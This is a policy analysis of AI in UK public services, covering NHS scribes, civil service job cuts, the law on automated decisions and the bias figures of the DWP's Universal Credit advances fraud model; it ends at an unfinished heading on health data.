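Emergency department staff used Tortus to see more people. Hello Rayo's *AI, enhancing the 'human connection' of the NHS* reported that the number of patients seen per shift rose by 13.4% and that initial notes took half as long. That is also a gain in human contact for someone in a crowded waiting room, though not the longer conversation people tend to imagine when they hear that AI will free up time.

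Studies abroad have looked more closely at AI scribes in individual appointments. For *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), observers in the Netherlands timed 535 consultations by 12 GPs, over two days without a scribe and two with one. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Singapore observed 169 consultations by nine hospital clinicians, who each worked one session with the scribe and one without. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* tested scribes in simulated primary care appointments.

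| Study | Time on paperwork | Time with patients |
|---|---|---|
| van Linschoten and colleagues | 43 seconds less per consultation | No significant change in length |
| Tan and colleagues | Down from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes | No significant change in length; eye contact up from 70% to 77% of the consultation |
| Simulated appointments | Down 69% | No significant change in length |

All three found a clear fall in paperwork, but none found longer appointments. The Dutch consultations were about a minute shorter with the scribe, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the time saved may therefore have been spent outside the consulting room.

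The Singapore study gives the best evidence of better contact within the same appointment. Multiplying the average appointment length by the share spent in eye contact gives about 8.0 minutes of eye contact without the scribe and 8.4 with it, a gain of roughly 24 seconds. In a survey answered by 39 patients, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. But the hospital had built the scribe, and the researchers recruited only clinicians who already used it often. The clinicians also chose which sessions to use it in, so they may have picked ones that suited it.

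Neither observational study used random assignment, which would have guarded against this. The Dutch study also had no comparison group, which can make a scribe look more effective than it is. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of earlier research, describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per patient, while colleagues without the scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. Only the difference between the two falls, about 12 seconds per patient, can be credited to the scribe.

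AI scribes may save more time in emergency care. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* analysed past records of 10,336 visits and found that doctors who used a scribe spent 73 seconds less on paperwork per patient, after adjusting for differences between patients. A doctor who saw 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes.

### What patients noticed

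Patients in the Dutch study rated their consultations about the same with and without the scribe. The researchers also interviewed 48 patients, most of whom had noticed no change in how the GP dealt with them. Some patients felt they had received more attention, and a few mentioned more eye contact. Nearly all the GPs said they had barely typed during consultations before, so the scribe had little typing to remove. A scribe will probably help most where the doctor used to spend the appointment facing a screen.

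With the time saved, most of the GPs ran less late, one dealt with more complaints in the same consultation, and others caught up on practice business. They generally did not lengthen their appointments, and nobody had told them to.

The scribe sometimes got in the way of human contact. One GP became less inclined to chat after finding that small talk made its summaries less accurate. Many GPs and patients thought a listening device could discourage people from raising domestic violence, addiction or mental health problems, but most patients said it would not stop them personally. GPs could also easily switch it off.

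None of this research covers social workers, who provide Hardman's best examples. They often write up their notes after a visit, away from the family, so an hour saved at the desk could be spent on another visit, unlike 43 seconds in a GP's surgery. Hardman gives no figures for how often saved time leads to more visits. A council that buys a scribe for its social workers could find out by counting their visits before and after.

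## Will AI cost public servants their jobs?

Half of the people in the Ipsos poll named job losses as one of AI's biggest risks, but they didn't say whether they meant public servants' jobs or jobs in general. If a tax office did the same work with fewer clerks, some of their fears would come true, but the change would also bring some of the lower costs that 26% listed as an opportunity.

Many people probably had the wider economy in mind. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults in April 2026, and 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created. But only 19% thought it would replace teachers or reduce their numbers, and only 12% thought so for doctors and 8% for care workers, compared with 46% for computer programmers. The survey did not cover tax officials or benefits staff, whose work is probably easier to automate than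 a care worker's.

There is little sign so far that AI has reduced the number of public servants. The civil service is close to its largest size in 20 years. The government plans cuts, mostly to save money, but the evidence that AI can do the work of the people who leave is weak.

### What the government plans to cut

In HM Treasury's *Spending Review June 2025* (2025), the government told departments to cut their administration budgets by at least 11% by 2028–29 and 16% by 2029–30, after allowing for inflation. It expected the cuts to save £2.2 billion in the final year and set aside £150 million for exit schemes, which pay staff to leave.

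Administration budgets cover the running of a department, including its policy, finance and personnel teams. Departments pay most of their frontline staff, such as prison officers and jobcentre workers, from other budgets, so a 16% cut in administration budgets doesn't mean 16% fewer civil servants. The table divides the 2025–26 administration budget of each of the three largest departments by its staff numbers for June 2026, taken from the Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers*.

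| Department | Administration budget | Staff | Budget per member of staff | Planned cut by 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | £554 million | over 90,000 | about £6,000 | 15% |
| Work and Pensions | £1,284 million | over 86,000 | about £15,000 | 15% |
| HMRC | £1,154 million | over 70,000 | about £16,000 | 17% |

Even HMRC's £16,000 is less than a full-time minimum-wage salary, so these budgets can cover only a minority of each department's staff. The cuts will fall mainly on head offices, but they will still eliminate jobs because salaries make up a large part of these budgets. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the extra cut in the final year "perhaps implausible".

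Police officers, teachers, NHS staff and council workers are not civil servants, and the same spending review included plans to increase the numbers of some of them. The government promised to put an extra 13,000 police officers, community support officers and special constables into neighbourhood policing, and to train thousands more GPs. The Treasury also expected higher productivity to save the NHS £17 billion over three years, all to be reinvested in patient care. These plans therefore threaten nurses' jobs less than those of policy advisers in London.

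The government has no official target for the number of civil servants. The closest it has come is a suggestion by Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, that savings could remove 10,000 posts, or about 2% of the total. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026), a study of AI in the civil service, mentions her suggestion.

Andy Burnham's government also wants a smaller civil service, partly for a different reason. Civil Service World's *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says* (2026) reported on a plan to give local areas more control over tax and funding. If work moves from Whitehall to mayors and councils, the civil service can shrink while the public sector stays the same size. John Healey, the Chancellor, made further promises in the October Budget. The Institute for Government's *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* responded by asking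 for something to back up the ambitious announcements.

### How many civil servants there are

In June 2026 the civil service had 523,185 full-time equivalent staff, a measure that counts two half-time workers as one. That was 450 fewer than in March but 6,235 more than a year earlier. *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* (Markson, 2026) reports that the March figure was the highest since 2005. These totals include officials working for the Scottish and Welsh governments, but not the separate Northern Ireland Civil Service.

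Civil service numbers fell slightly in the spring, only the third quarterly fall since the middle of 2016, when there were 384,230 civil servants. The Institute for Government thinks that exit schemes probably explain at least part of the fall, and that it is far from clear whether a new downward trend has begun. At the past year's growth rate, the civil service would replace 10,000 lost posts in about 19 months.

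Fewer people have left under the exit schemes than the government expected. In December 2025 Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, said about 5,000 officials would leave under 36 schemes by the end of March 2026. Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* puts the number of voluntary exits in 2025–26 at 2,690. That was more than four times as many as the year before, but total departures fell, so fewer people must have resigned, retired or left for other reasons.

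### Cuts to save money and cuts because of AI

The Treasury's explanation of the 16% cut refers to exit schemes, efficiencies and a more cost-conscious culture, including less travel, but not to AI.

AI is meant to help the civil service cope with smaller budgets, which will fall whether or not it works. Civil Service World's *spending review 2025 everything you need to know* lists digitising as one of the Treasury's three principles for a more productive state, alongside cost-consciousness and a leaner, higher-skilled civil service. The Starmer government also told officials that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that AI or other digital tools could do better, faster and to the same standard.

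HMRC, which has moved more than three-quarters of its contact with the public to digital or automated channels, added 4,165 staff in the year to June 2026, two-thirds of the civil service's net growth. If AI were already replacing officials, staff numbers should have fallen first in departments like HMRC that handle huge volumes of routine enquiries and claims. The Cabinet Office, which mostly coordinates other departments, lost 800 of its 6,190 staff in the last three months of 2025. *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter* (Markson, 2026) links that fall to exit schemes the department had opened early in the year. DSIT, then the department responsible for AI, grew fastest, by 7.2%.

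The civil service has also had much deeper cuts without AI. It shrank by 19% between 2010 and 2016, when governments were reducing public spending.

The Department for Business and Trade is a harder case because its 2026 restructure is labelled "AI-enabled". Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026), an opinion article from July, criticised the plan and argued that reform should involve staff instead of being imposed on them. The department also has to cut its administration budget by 15%, so it might have needed a restructure anyway. The label is not evidence of how many of the affected posts AI could replace.

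### How much time and money AI saves

MPs cited the claim that digitisation could save £45 billion a year as an example of hype. That figure covers much more than AI. It is more than three times departments' combined administration budgets of about £14 billion, so most of the saving would have to come from services rather than administration. Departments' own efficiency plans in the spending review are far smaller, totalling £14 billion over several years.

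Trials of AI assistants, which draft and summarise documents for office staff, have produced conflicting results. Darren Hardman of Microsoft cited government trials that suggested the assistants save about 20 minutes a day. Otto and Donaghy cite a news report that another government trial, of Microsoft's Copilot, found no clear boost to productivity.

Both results could be right, because an official can save time on a task without getting more done overall. Otto and Donaghy describe two ways this happens. Someone may use AI to write a report quickly and leave a colleague to correct it, so the team gains nothing. Or new work may fill the time saved. GPs who used AI scribes similarly spent the minutes they saved on catching up.

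Employers also report more benefit from AI than workers do. In the King's College London study, 86% of the employers using AI said it had improved productivity. Of the workers who used AI, only 33% said it made them better at their jobs, and 47% said it made no difference. The employers came from private businesses and the workers from the general public, so the two groups were not describing the same workplaces. Still, a government that relied on managers' impressions could easily overestimate how many staff it can do without.

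Small time savings are hard to turn into job cuts, even when they are real. A civil servant on a 37-hour week works 444 minutes a day, so it takes about 22 people saving 20 minutes each to free one full-time post. If they do different jobs in different teams, no manager can remove a post without leaving someone's work undone. Most use of AI in government is scattered like this. Among the civil service managers in Otto and Donaghy's survey who had come across AI at work, nine in ten mentioned only basic, personal uses.

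### From one minute to 630 posts

A 2024 study led by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that about 84% of 143 million complex government transactions a year were highly automatable. It estimated that saving one minute on each transaction would save about 1,200 years of work annually. The table starts from that figure and adds further assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
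|---|---|---|
| Add up the minutes | AI saves one minute on each of 143 million transactions | 2.4 million hours |
| Convert hours to years of work | One person works about 1,990 hours a year | 1,200 years of work |
| Allow for holidays and other leave | One person works about 1,600 hours a year | 1,490 years of work |
| Leave out the harder transactions | AI saves time on only 84% of them | 1,250 years of work |
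| Turn spare time into posts | Managers can combine half of it into whole jobs | 630 posts |

The institute's total implies a working year of about 1,990 hours, or 38 hours a week with no time off. A shorter, more realistic year raises the number of posts. The last step, allowing for how much of the spare time managers could use, lowers it. This step is the least certain because nobody knows that share. Managers might be able to use nearly all the spare time in a large processing centre where everyone does the same task, but almost none in a small policy team.

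The result, 630 posts, is about 0.1% of the civil service. It leaves out the cost of the software and the staff who would run it.

The one-minute saving is only an illustration. If AI saved ten minutes per transaction, the same calculation would give about 6,300 posts, roughly as many as the civil service added in the year to June 2026. Software that handled whole cases could save more. One official told Otto and Donaghy about helping to automate a process that had needed more than 100 staff. Automation like that would affect jobs far more than an assistant that helps everyone write emails a little faster.

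### What public service leaders expect

The 118 leaders interviewed for *The State of the State* disagreed about whether AI would lead to fewer staff. One expected it to be "a big part of how we get 20 per cent smaller". Another, the senior civil servant who complained of techno-utopianism, said no AI case study would "transform government's cost base".

Deloitte doesn't name the organisation that was to become 20% smaller, or say whether the speaker meant its staff or its budget. If the speaker meant staff, the cut would be about as deep as the one across the whole civil service between 2010 and 2016. Deloitte also reports a belief among officials, unrelated to AI, that Whitehall should shrink because it had grown so much since 2016.

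A third interviewee thought that AI could greatly improve the public's experience of services but that the government "won't want to make thousands of civil servants redundant". On this view, the obstacle is political and would remain even if the technology worked perfectly.

Others described AI as a way to get more done with the same staff. One said that if AI could take away 80% of the "grunt work", staff could do more. Some services are already short of workers. A senior civil servant said a lack of planners and building control officers was slowing progress towards the target of 1.5 million new homes, and another said recruitment was the main problem in probation. AI that saved a probation officer an hour a day would probably help cover vacancies before it threatened anyone's job.

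Several leaders expected the larger changes to come from AI agents, not from tools that draft text. One predicted that agents would transform casework. A director at a government supplier agreed that agents were the next major advance but warned that departments would first have to deal with their old computer systems. Deloitte found that most officials were clear about using AI to improve efficiency but much vaguer about more ambitious uses. It published selected quotations and did not count how many people held each view, so the interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

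The leaders' doubts may also soon be out of date. The chief executive of one agency said that what AI agents could do had "completely changed" between January and June. A trial from 2024 or 2025 is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do by 2029–30, when the deepest budget cuts take effect.

### What the unions and their members think

Civil service unions welcomed the extra investment in the 2025 spending review but said staff in departments facing cuts would fear for their jobs, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review 2025*. The FDA, a union for managers and professionals in public service, supported Otto and Donaghy's study. The Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to the Labour Party, published the study in March 2026 and had editorial independence, though Donaghy was a research intern at the union.

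The researchers surveyed 2,067 FDA members in August and September 2025. Most were keen on AI, and they were more confident about its benefits for the public than for themselves.

| View of AI at work | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It will improve how my department serves the public | 62% | 17% |
| It will improve my job satisfaction | 46% | 26% |
| I want my department to adopt it more quickly | 41% | 34% |

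Among respondents, 79% were at least slightly concerned about AI in their department, and 49% were at least moderately concerned. Of those who had not tried to use AI to improve their team's work, more said they were holding back because of risks to the public (36%) than because of the effect on their own job (13%). Some were much more suspicious, including one who accused the department of introducing AI "years before it's ready in order to cut jobs".

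These members are probably less exposed to automation than most public servants. The survey lists grades from middle management upwards and has no category for the clerks and call handlers whose work is easiest to automate. Members with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to reply.

Only 29% of the members had been consulted about AI at work. The study calls on the government to agree protections with the unions and to retrain people whose jobs are at risk.

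### The case against cutting staff first

Otto and Donaghy accept that AI could save money, but argue that the government must invest before it cuts. When a new system is introduced, productivity falls before it rises, because staff have to learn the new system while still running the old one. If managers cut jobs during that dip, the people who remain are too busy to make the new system work, and some of those who understood the old one have gone. Mistakes then create extra work, as people ring up or complain about things that should have gone right the first time. Departments may then have to pay for expensive temporary staff.

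Some civil servants in the survey said this was already happening. One described two years of "permanent reorganisation" that had stifled attempts to use AI.

The study's American example is less convincing. Otto and Donaghy say that the Department of Government Efficiency, which made rapid cuts to the federal government in 2025, cost taxpayers at least $21.7 billion. That estimate comes from the office of Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator who opposed the cuts.

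The Treasury can also cite British experience in reply. The original Government Digital Service, founded in 2011, saved nearly £4 billion in four years by Otto and Donaghy's own account. The civil service was shrinking fast in those years, so deep cuts and successful digital reform can happen together. Otto and Donaghy reply that the progress did not last, because the service lost its leaders in 2015 and never won over the rest of government.

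Waiting until a new system works before cutting a department's budget also carries a risk. The department has little reason to stop doing anything, and staff may fill the time they save. Otto and Donaghy propose letting departments keep a limited share of the savings they can prove and spend it on their workforce. That would give managers a reason to look for savings, but the scheme depends on measuring those savings, and the public sector has no agreed definition of productivity.

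### What private employers have done

Private companies have gone further than the government in cutting jobs because of AI. Opinium surveyed 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten employees for the King's College London study. Of the 460 businesses that used AI, 22% had made roles redundant or reduced hiring specifically because of it.

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), the press release for the study, describes this as a fifth of all employers. That is about right, since counting the businesses that don't use AI lowers the share from 22% to 20%. However, the answer covers both unfilled vacancies and dismissals, so a company that left one vacancy unfilled counts the same as one that dismissed 500 people.

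| Size of business | Cut roles or hiring because of AI | Businesses using AI in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 49 staff | 9% | 88 |
| 50 to 249 | 24% | 194 |
| 250 to 999 | 29% | 94 |
| 1,000 or more | 23% | 84 |

Small businesses were clearly less likely to have made cuts. The differences among the other three groups could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the largest employers, which are most like government departments, are cutting more than medium-sized ones.

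The 101 businesses that made the cuts gave mixed assessments of their own decisions. A third (33%) said efficiency had improved with no significant downside, and 32% said it had improved but the cuts had brought problems such as skills gaps or low morale. Another 18% had noticed little effect, and 12% said the cuts had created more problems than they solved.

Most employers who gained from AI said they had put the gains to other uses, most commonly buying more technology (41%), moving staff to more valuable work (40%) and improving products or services (37%). Only 12% of businesses using AI gave staff shortages as a main reason for adopting it, and the public sector may differ most on this point.

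Half of the employers said they would see AI redundancies as a straightforward business decision or a positive step. Ministers would have to defend redundancies to voters, and would find it easier to leave posts empty when people move on. The King's study describes research by Bouke Klein Teeselink, an academic at the college, who found that British firms more exposed to AI had already reduced hiring, mostly for junior positions. If the same happens in government, it will show up in departments' junior recruitment figures well before it appears in their redundancy figures.

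## What protects people when AI decides about them or handles their data?

In the Ipsos poll, 47% of people worried that over-reliance on technology would reduce human oversight, and 46% worried about privacy and data security. British law offers some protection against both. If software alone refuses someone a benefit, they can ask how it reached the decision and have a human review it. These rights don't apply if an official played a real part in the decision, and the claimant may be unable to tell whether the official studied the case or just clicked "approve".

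Parliament loosened the rules in 2025, and the regulator hasn't finished its guidance on them. The best-documented British example is a model that looks for fraud in claims for benefit advances. Officials make every decision to refuse an advance, but the model flags older people and foreign nationals for checks unusually often.

### How the law changed

Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, used to restrict automated decisions. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, a guide from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes these as decisions made without any human involvement. People had a right not to be subject to one that had a legal or similarly serious effect on them, unless they had explicitly consented, a contract made the decision necessary, or another law authorised it.

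The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines an automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect |
| 22B | Restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity |
| 22C | Requires four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result |
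| 22D | Lets ministers specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament agree |

An organisation can now generally let software make significant decisions by itself, as long as it provides the required safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's summary that the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". People therefore have to do more to protect themselves, because they must notice a bad decision and object to it.

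The change may matter less for benefits than for bank loans or job applications. Government departments could already use the old exception for decisions authorised by law, and much of their work involves sensitive data, which still has stricter rules. Software can make a significant decision using someone's health records only if that person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and a law or contract provides for the decision.

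The new articles came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A statutory procedure for data protection complaints followed on 19 June, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

The detailed guidance is taking longer. Since 12 May the ICO has had a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). On 31 March it had already published draft guidance for consultation, which will inform the code, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). On 13 November the contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

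The police and intelligence services have their own versions of the rules. Police can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid harming an investigation, if a human properly reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside the rules even if an official had that opportunity and ignored it.

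### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Departments have a political reason to keep officials involved, since only 4% of people told the ONS they would trust AI with decision-making in government. They also have a legal reason, because the four safeguards don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is short for automated decision-making), the draft guidance says the human should:

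- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and other factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants officials to apply these tests to every case. Checking a sample of decisions isn't enough, because people whose cases fall outside the sample get no human involvement. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. Organisations should also keep a record of what the human did.

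These standards are demanding, but they are still only the regulator's draft interpretation. Article 22D also lets ministers set a lower standard for particular kinds of case. A future government could decide that a brief look at a screen counts as meaningful involvement, if it got the regulations through Parliament.

### One benefit claim under these rules

Imagine a woman who stops work because of a back injury and claims help with her rent. Software compares her answers with those in past claims, rates her as unlikely to qualify, and refuses her claim. Her rights depend on the answers to four questions.

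1. *Did the software make a decision?* The ICO's draft says that a decision involves evaluating someone's personal information. If the software had only applied a fixed rule, such as refusing everyone with savings above a certain limit, the ICO would probably treat the decision as made by the people who set the rule. Here the software weighed up her circumstances, so it did make a decision.
2. *Was it significant?* Yes. The ICO gives refusal of housing support as an example of a legal effect.
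3. *Was a human meaningfully involved?* No.
4. *Could the department use software this way?* The claim includes health information, so the department would need either her explicit consent or legal authority and a substantial public interest.

If the department did have the right to do this, it must still tell her about the decision. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says a general privacy notice is not enough and the explanation should cover the factors that counted in her case. She can then send more evidence, such as a letter from her doctor, and ask for a human to review the refusal. The reviewer must have the power to reverse the decision. The department has one month to act on her request, or three if the case is complex, and none of the four safeguards requires it to pay her rent in the meantime.

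If the software only recommends refusal, and an official reads her medical evidence, understands how the software can go wrong and is free to overrule it, then a human has made the decision and the four safeguards no longer apply. She can still use the ordinary benefits appeal process, but these articles don't entitle her to be told how the software assessed her.

If the official clicks "approve" without reading anything, the law treats the decision as automated, and she should have all four rights. But the department classifies its own decisions and will probably describe the official's role as meaningful. The refusal letter may look the same whether or not the decision was automated. She could complain to the department and then to the ICO, but Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics accused the ICO of ignoring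 thousands of complaints and were threatening legal action.

### Why an official may not be a real check

An official who has to clear 100 cases in a 444-minute working day has less than four and a half minutes for each. Agreeing with the software takes seconds, but overruling it could mean reading a file, writing down reasons and answering to a manager if the decision turns out badly.

The software may also be right most of the time. If it gets 95 of those 100 cases right, an official who approves everything will be right just as often and will look efficient. But the check is meant to catch the other five, and the official doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

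Even experts tend to defer to a machine. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Benefits officers do different work, so their error rates could be higher or lower, but training doesn't remove the problem.

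The ICO has found weak human checks in recruitment. According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, many employers told the ICO that a human reviewed their software's decisions, but the review was often inconsistent or superficial. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator as saying that more safeguards are needed than its evidence suggests are in place. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that meaningful human involvement is inconsistent in practice. Public bodies may do better than employers, but they work under similar time pressure.

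One remedy is to hide the software's advice until the official has reached a view. Another is to mix some ordinary cases in with the suspicious ones, so that the official can't assume every case is suspect. The DWP, the benefits department, uses versions of both.

### The benefit advances model

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance to pay their bills before their first regular payment. In 2024–25 the DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. Some people steal these payments by inventing a claim or using false details.

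Since May 2022 a machine learning model has checked Universal Credit advance requests for signs of fraud. The model, trained on the outcomes of past requests, estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. If the risk is high, an official reviews the available evidence and decides whether to pay. The DWP used to require all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, so technology has again reduced human contact, though many claimants were probably glad to avoid the trip.

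The official doesn't see a risk score or know that the model made the referral. The DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated low-risk. These are sensible precautions against officials deferring to the model. But an official who doesn't know a model was involved can't allow for its known weaknesses or tell a claimant that one was used.

According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as choosing requests at random. Genuine claimants whom it flags typically wait one extra day for their money.

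The financial savings are small. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* puts them at an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022, about half of one per cent of the advances paid in a single year. The DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve fraud on advances. Both claims could be right if the model also deters fraudsters or if other controls caused most of the fall.

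In its assessment, the DWP says there is "no automated decision making by the model" because a human makes every decision on a flagged request, but it also refers to requests that are "approved automatically". Under the ICO's draft, approving a benefit can be as significant a decision as refusing one, so some of these approvals may count as automated decisions, though few people will want to contest them.

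### Whom the model flagged

The DWP compared how often the model flagged different groups in 2024–25 and how often officials then refused the advance. It counted a refusal as a correct referral. A ratio of 1 means a group had the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
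| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but officials were much less likely to find a reason to refuse the older people it flagged. Suppose each age group made 10,000 requests, the model flagged 100 from the younger group, and officials refused half of those. With the DWP's ratios, the model would flag 280 requests from the older group, and officials would refuse 81. Officials would then pay 199 of the older people the model had flagged, compared with 50 of the younger ones.

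The DWP advises caution about the alarming figure for people aged 66 and over because the sample is so small, at only 0.1% of the data. Most people that age can't claim Universal Credit, and those in the data qualified through a partner or were moving from tax credits.

Nationality is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what people mean by fairness. Flagged foreign and British nationals were about equally likely to be refused, so a flag was about as reliable for one group as for the other. But the model flagged foreign nationals at more than twice the rate of British nationals, so honest foreign nationals were also more than twice as likely to face an extra check. When refusal rates differ between groups, a model generally can't make its flags equally reliable for each group and also check honest people in each group at the same rate.

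Under the DWP's test, a group that the model flags more often should also have a higher share of correct referrals, so both ratios should be on the same side of 1. The model failed this test for people over 45 and for foreign nationals.

The test is too easy to pass because it ignores the size of the ratios. The DWP called the result for couples a "good" outcome because both of their ratios were below 1. Yet the model flagged couples almost as often as single people, and its referrals of couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct. The model flagged people with a reported illness much less often than other people, but its referrals of them were also only about half as likely to be correct.

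A referral counts as "correct" if an official refused the advance, whether or not anyone proved fraud. Officials can make mistakes or be prejudiced. If they were harsher on foreign nationals, for example, the model's referrals of foreign nationals would look more accurate than they were.

The assessment also has no results for eight of the nine characteristics that equality law protects. The DWP could measure only age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others, such as race, sex and disability.

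### The department's case and its critics'

The DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It argued that the alternatives were to let fraudsters take the money or to make every claimant prove their circumstances first. Officials always decide flagged requests, a refused claimant can apply again, and a refusal doesn't end the underlying Universal Credit claim. The DWP also promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps by age and nationality, and then repeat the analysis.

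Two official bodies have offered some reassurance. An ICO inquiry into algorithms in the welfare system found no evidence that they had harmed claimants, according to Local Government Lawyer's *No evidence benefits claimants subjected to harms or financial detriment*. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, visited the DWP and saw some classified information. It accepted that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and decided in August 2026 to take no further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

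That finding doesn't explain the gap. A model that isn't given people's nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often if it uses other information that differs between the groups, such as how long a person has had a British bank account. The DWP keeps the model's inputs secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they include such information.

Critics object to the secrecy as much as to the results. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, says the DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The group's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* also says that the model scores almost a million requests a year and that other models in development could discriminate. Amnesty International told MPs that the DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's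 UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

Most of what the public now knows was released because of outside pressure. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an earlier 11-page analysis, which found gaps related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the DWP had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" then either. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, citing the charity's evidence, concluded that the DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The DWP then agreed to publish its analysis, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

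Ministers still say little about how AI is used on benefit claims. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is presumably accurate, because the advances model sends requests to an official to check before payment. But the reply didn't mention the model or give any rates.

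The next model could affect many more people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the DWP was testing AI to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions. By March 2025, reviewers had examined 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, over a hundred times as much as the advances model. The DWP expects the reviews to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. If the new model has similar gaps, more people will have to find documents and answer questions about benefits they already depend on.

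### The public register of algorithms

The government has a public register where departments are supposed to describe the algorithms they use. Each entry follows a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers a tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight.

The register was incomplete at first. In late 2024 Tech Monitor reported that it listed nine tools, although records showed public authorities using at least 55. No Whitehall department had registered its AI systems, despite a requirement to do so. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough" the need to be open about algorithms.

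Departments have added entries since, but an entry can leave out a great deal. The DWP published one for the advances model on 16 December 2025, more than three and a half years after it began using the model. In 17 fields of that entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP says only that it has withheld the information under freedom of information law. The withheld information includes the model's name, which is also the entry's title, as well as how often the DWP uses the model, the data used to train it and how the DWP cleaned that data.

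Some secrecy is reasonable, since a fraudster who knew exactly what the model looked for could avoid it. This is a better reason to withhold the model's inputs than to withhold the number of people it flags. The risks section lists no risks and repeats the DWP's conclusion that concerns about discrimination are minimal. The staff training section is marked "N/A".

The register also doesn't tell people what happened in their own case. A claimant could learn that the DWP uses a fraud model, but not whether the model had flagged them. The Independent Monitoring Authority nevertheless cited the entry as one reason it was reassured.

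### Who can see health data

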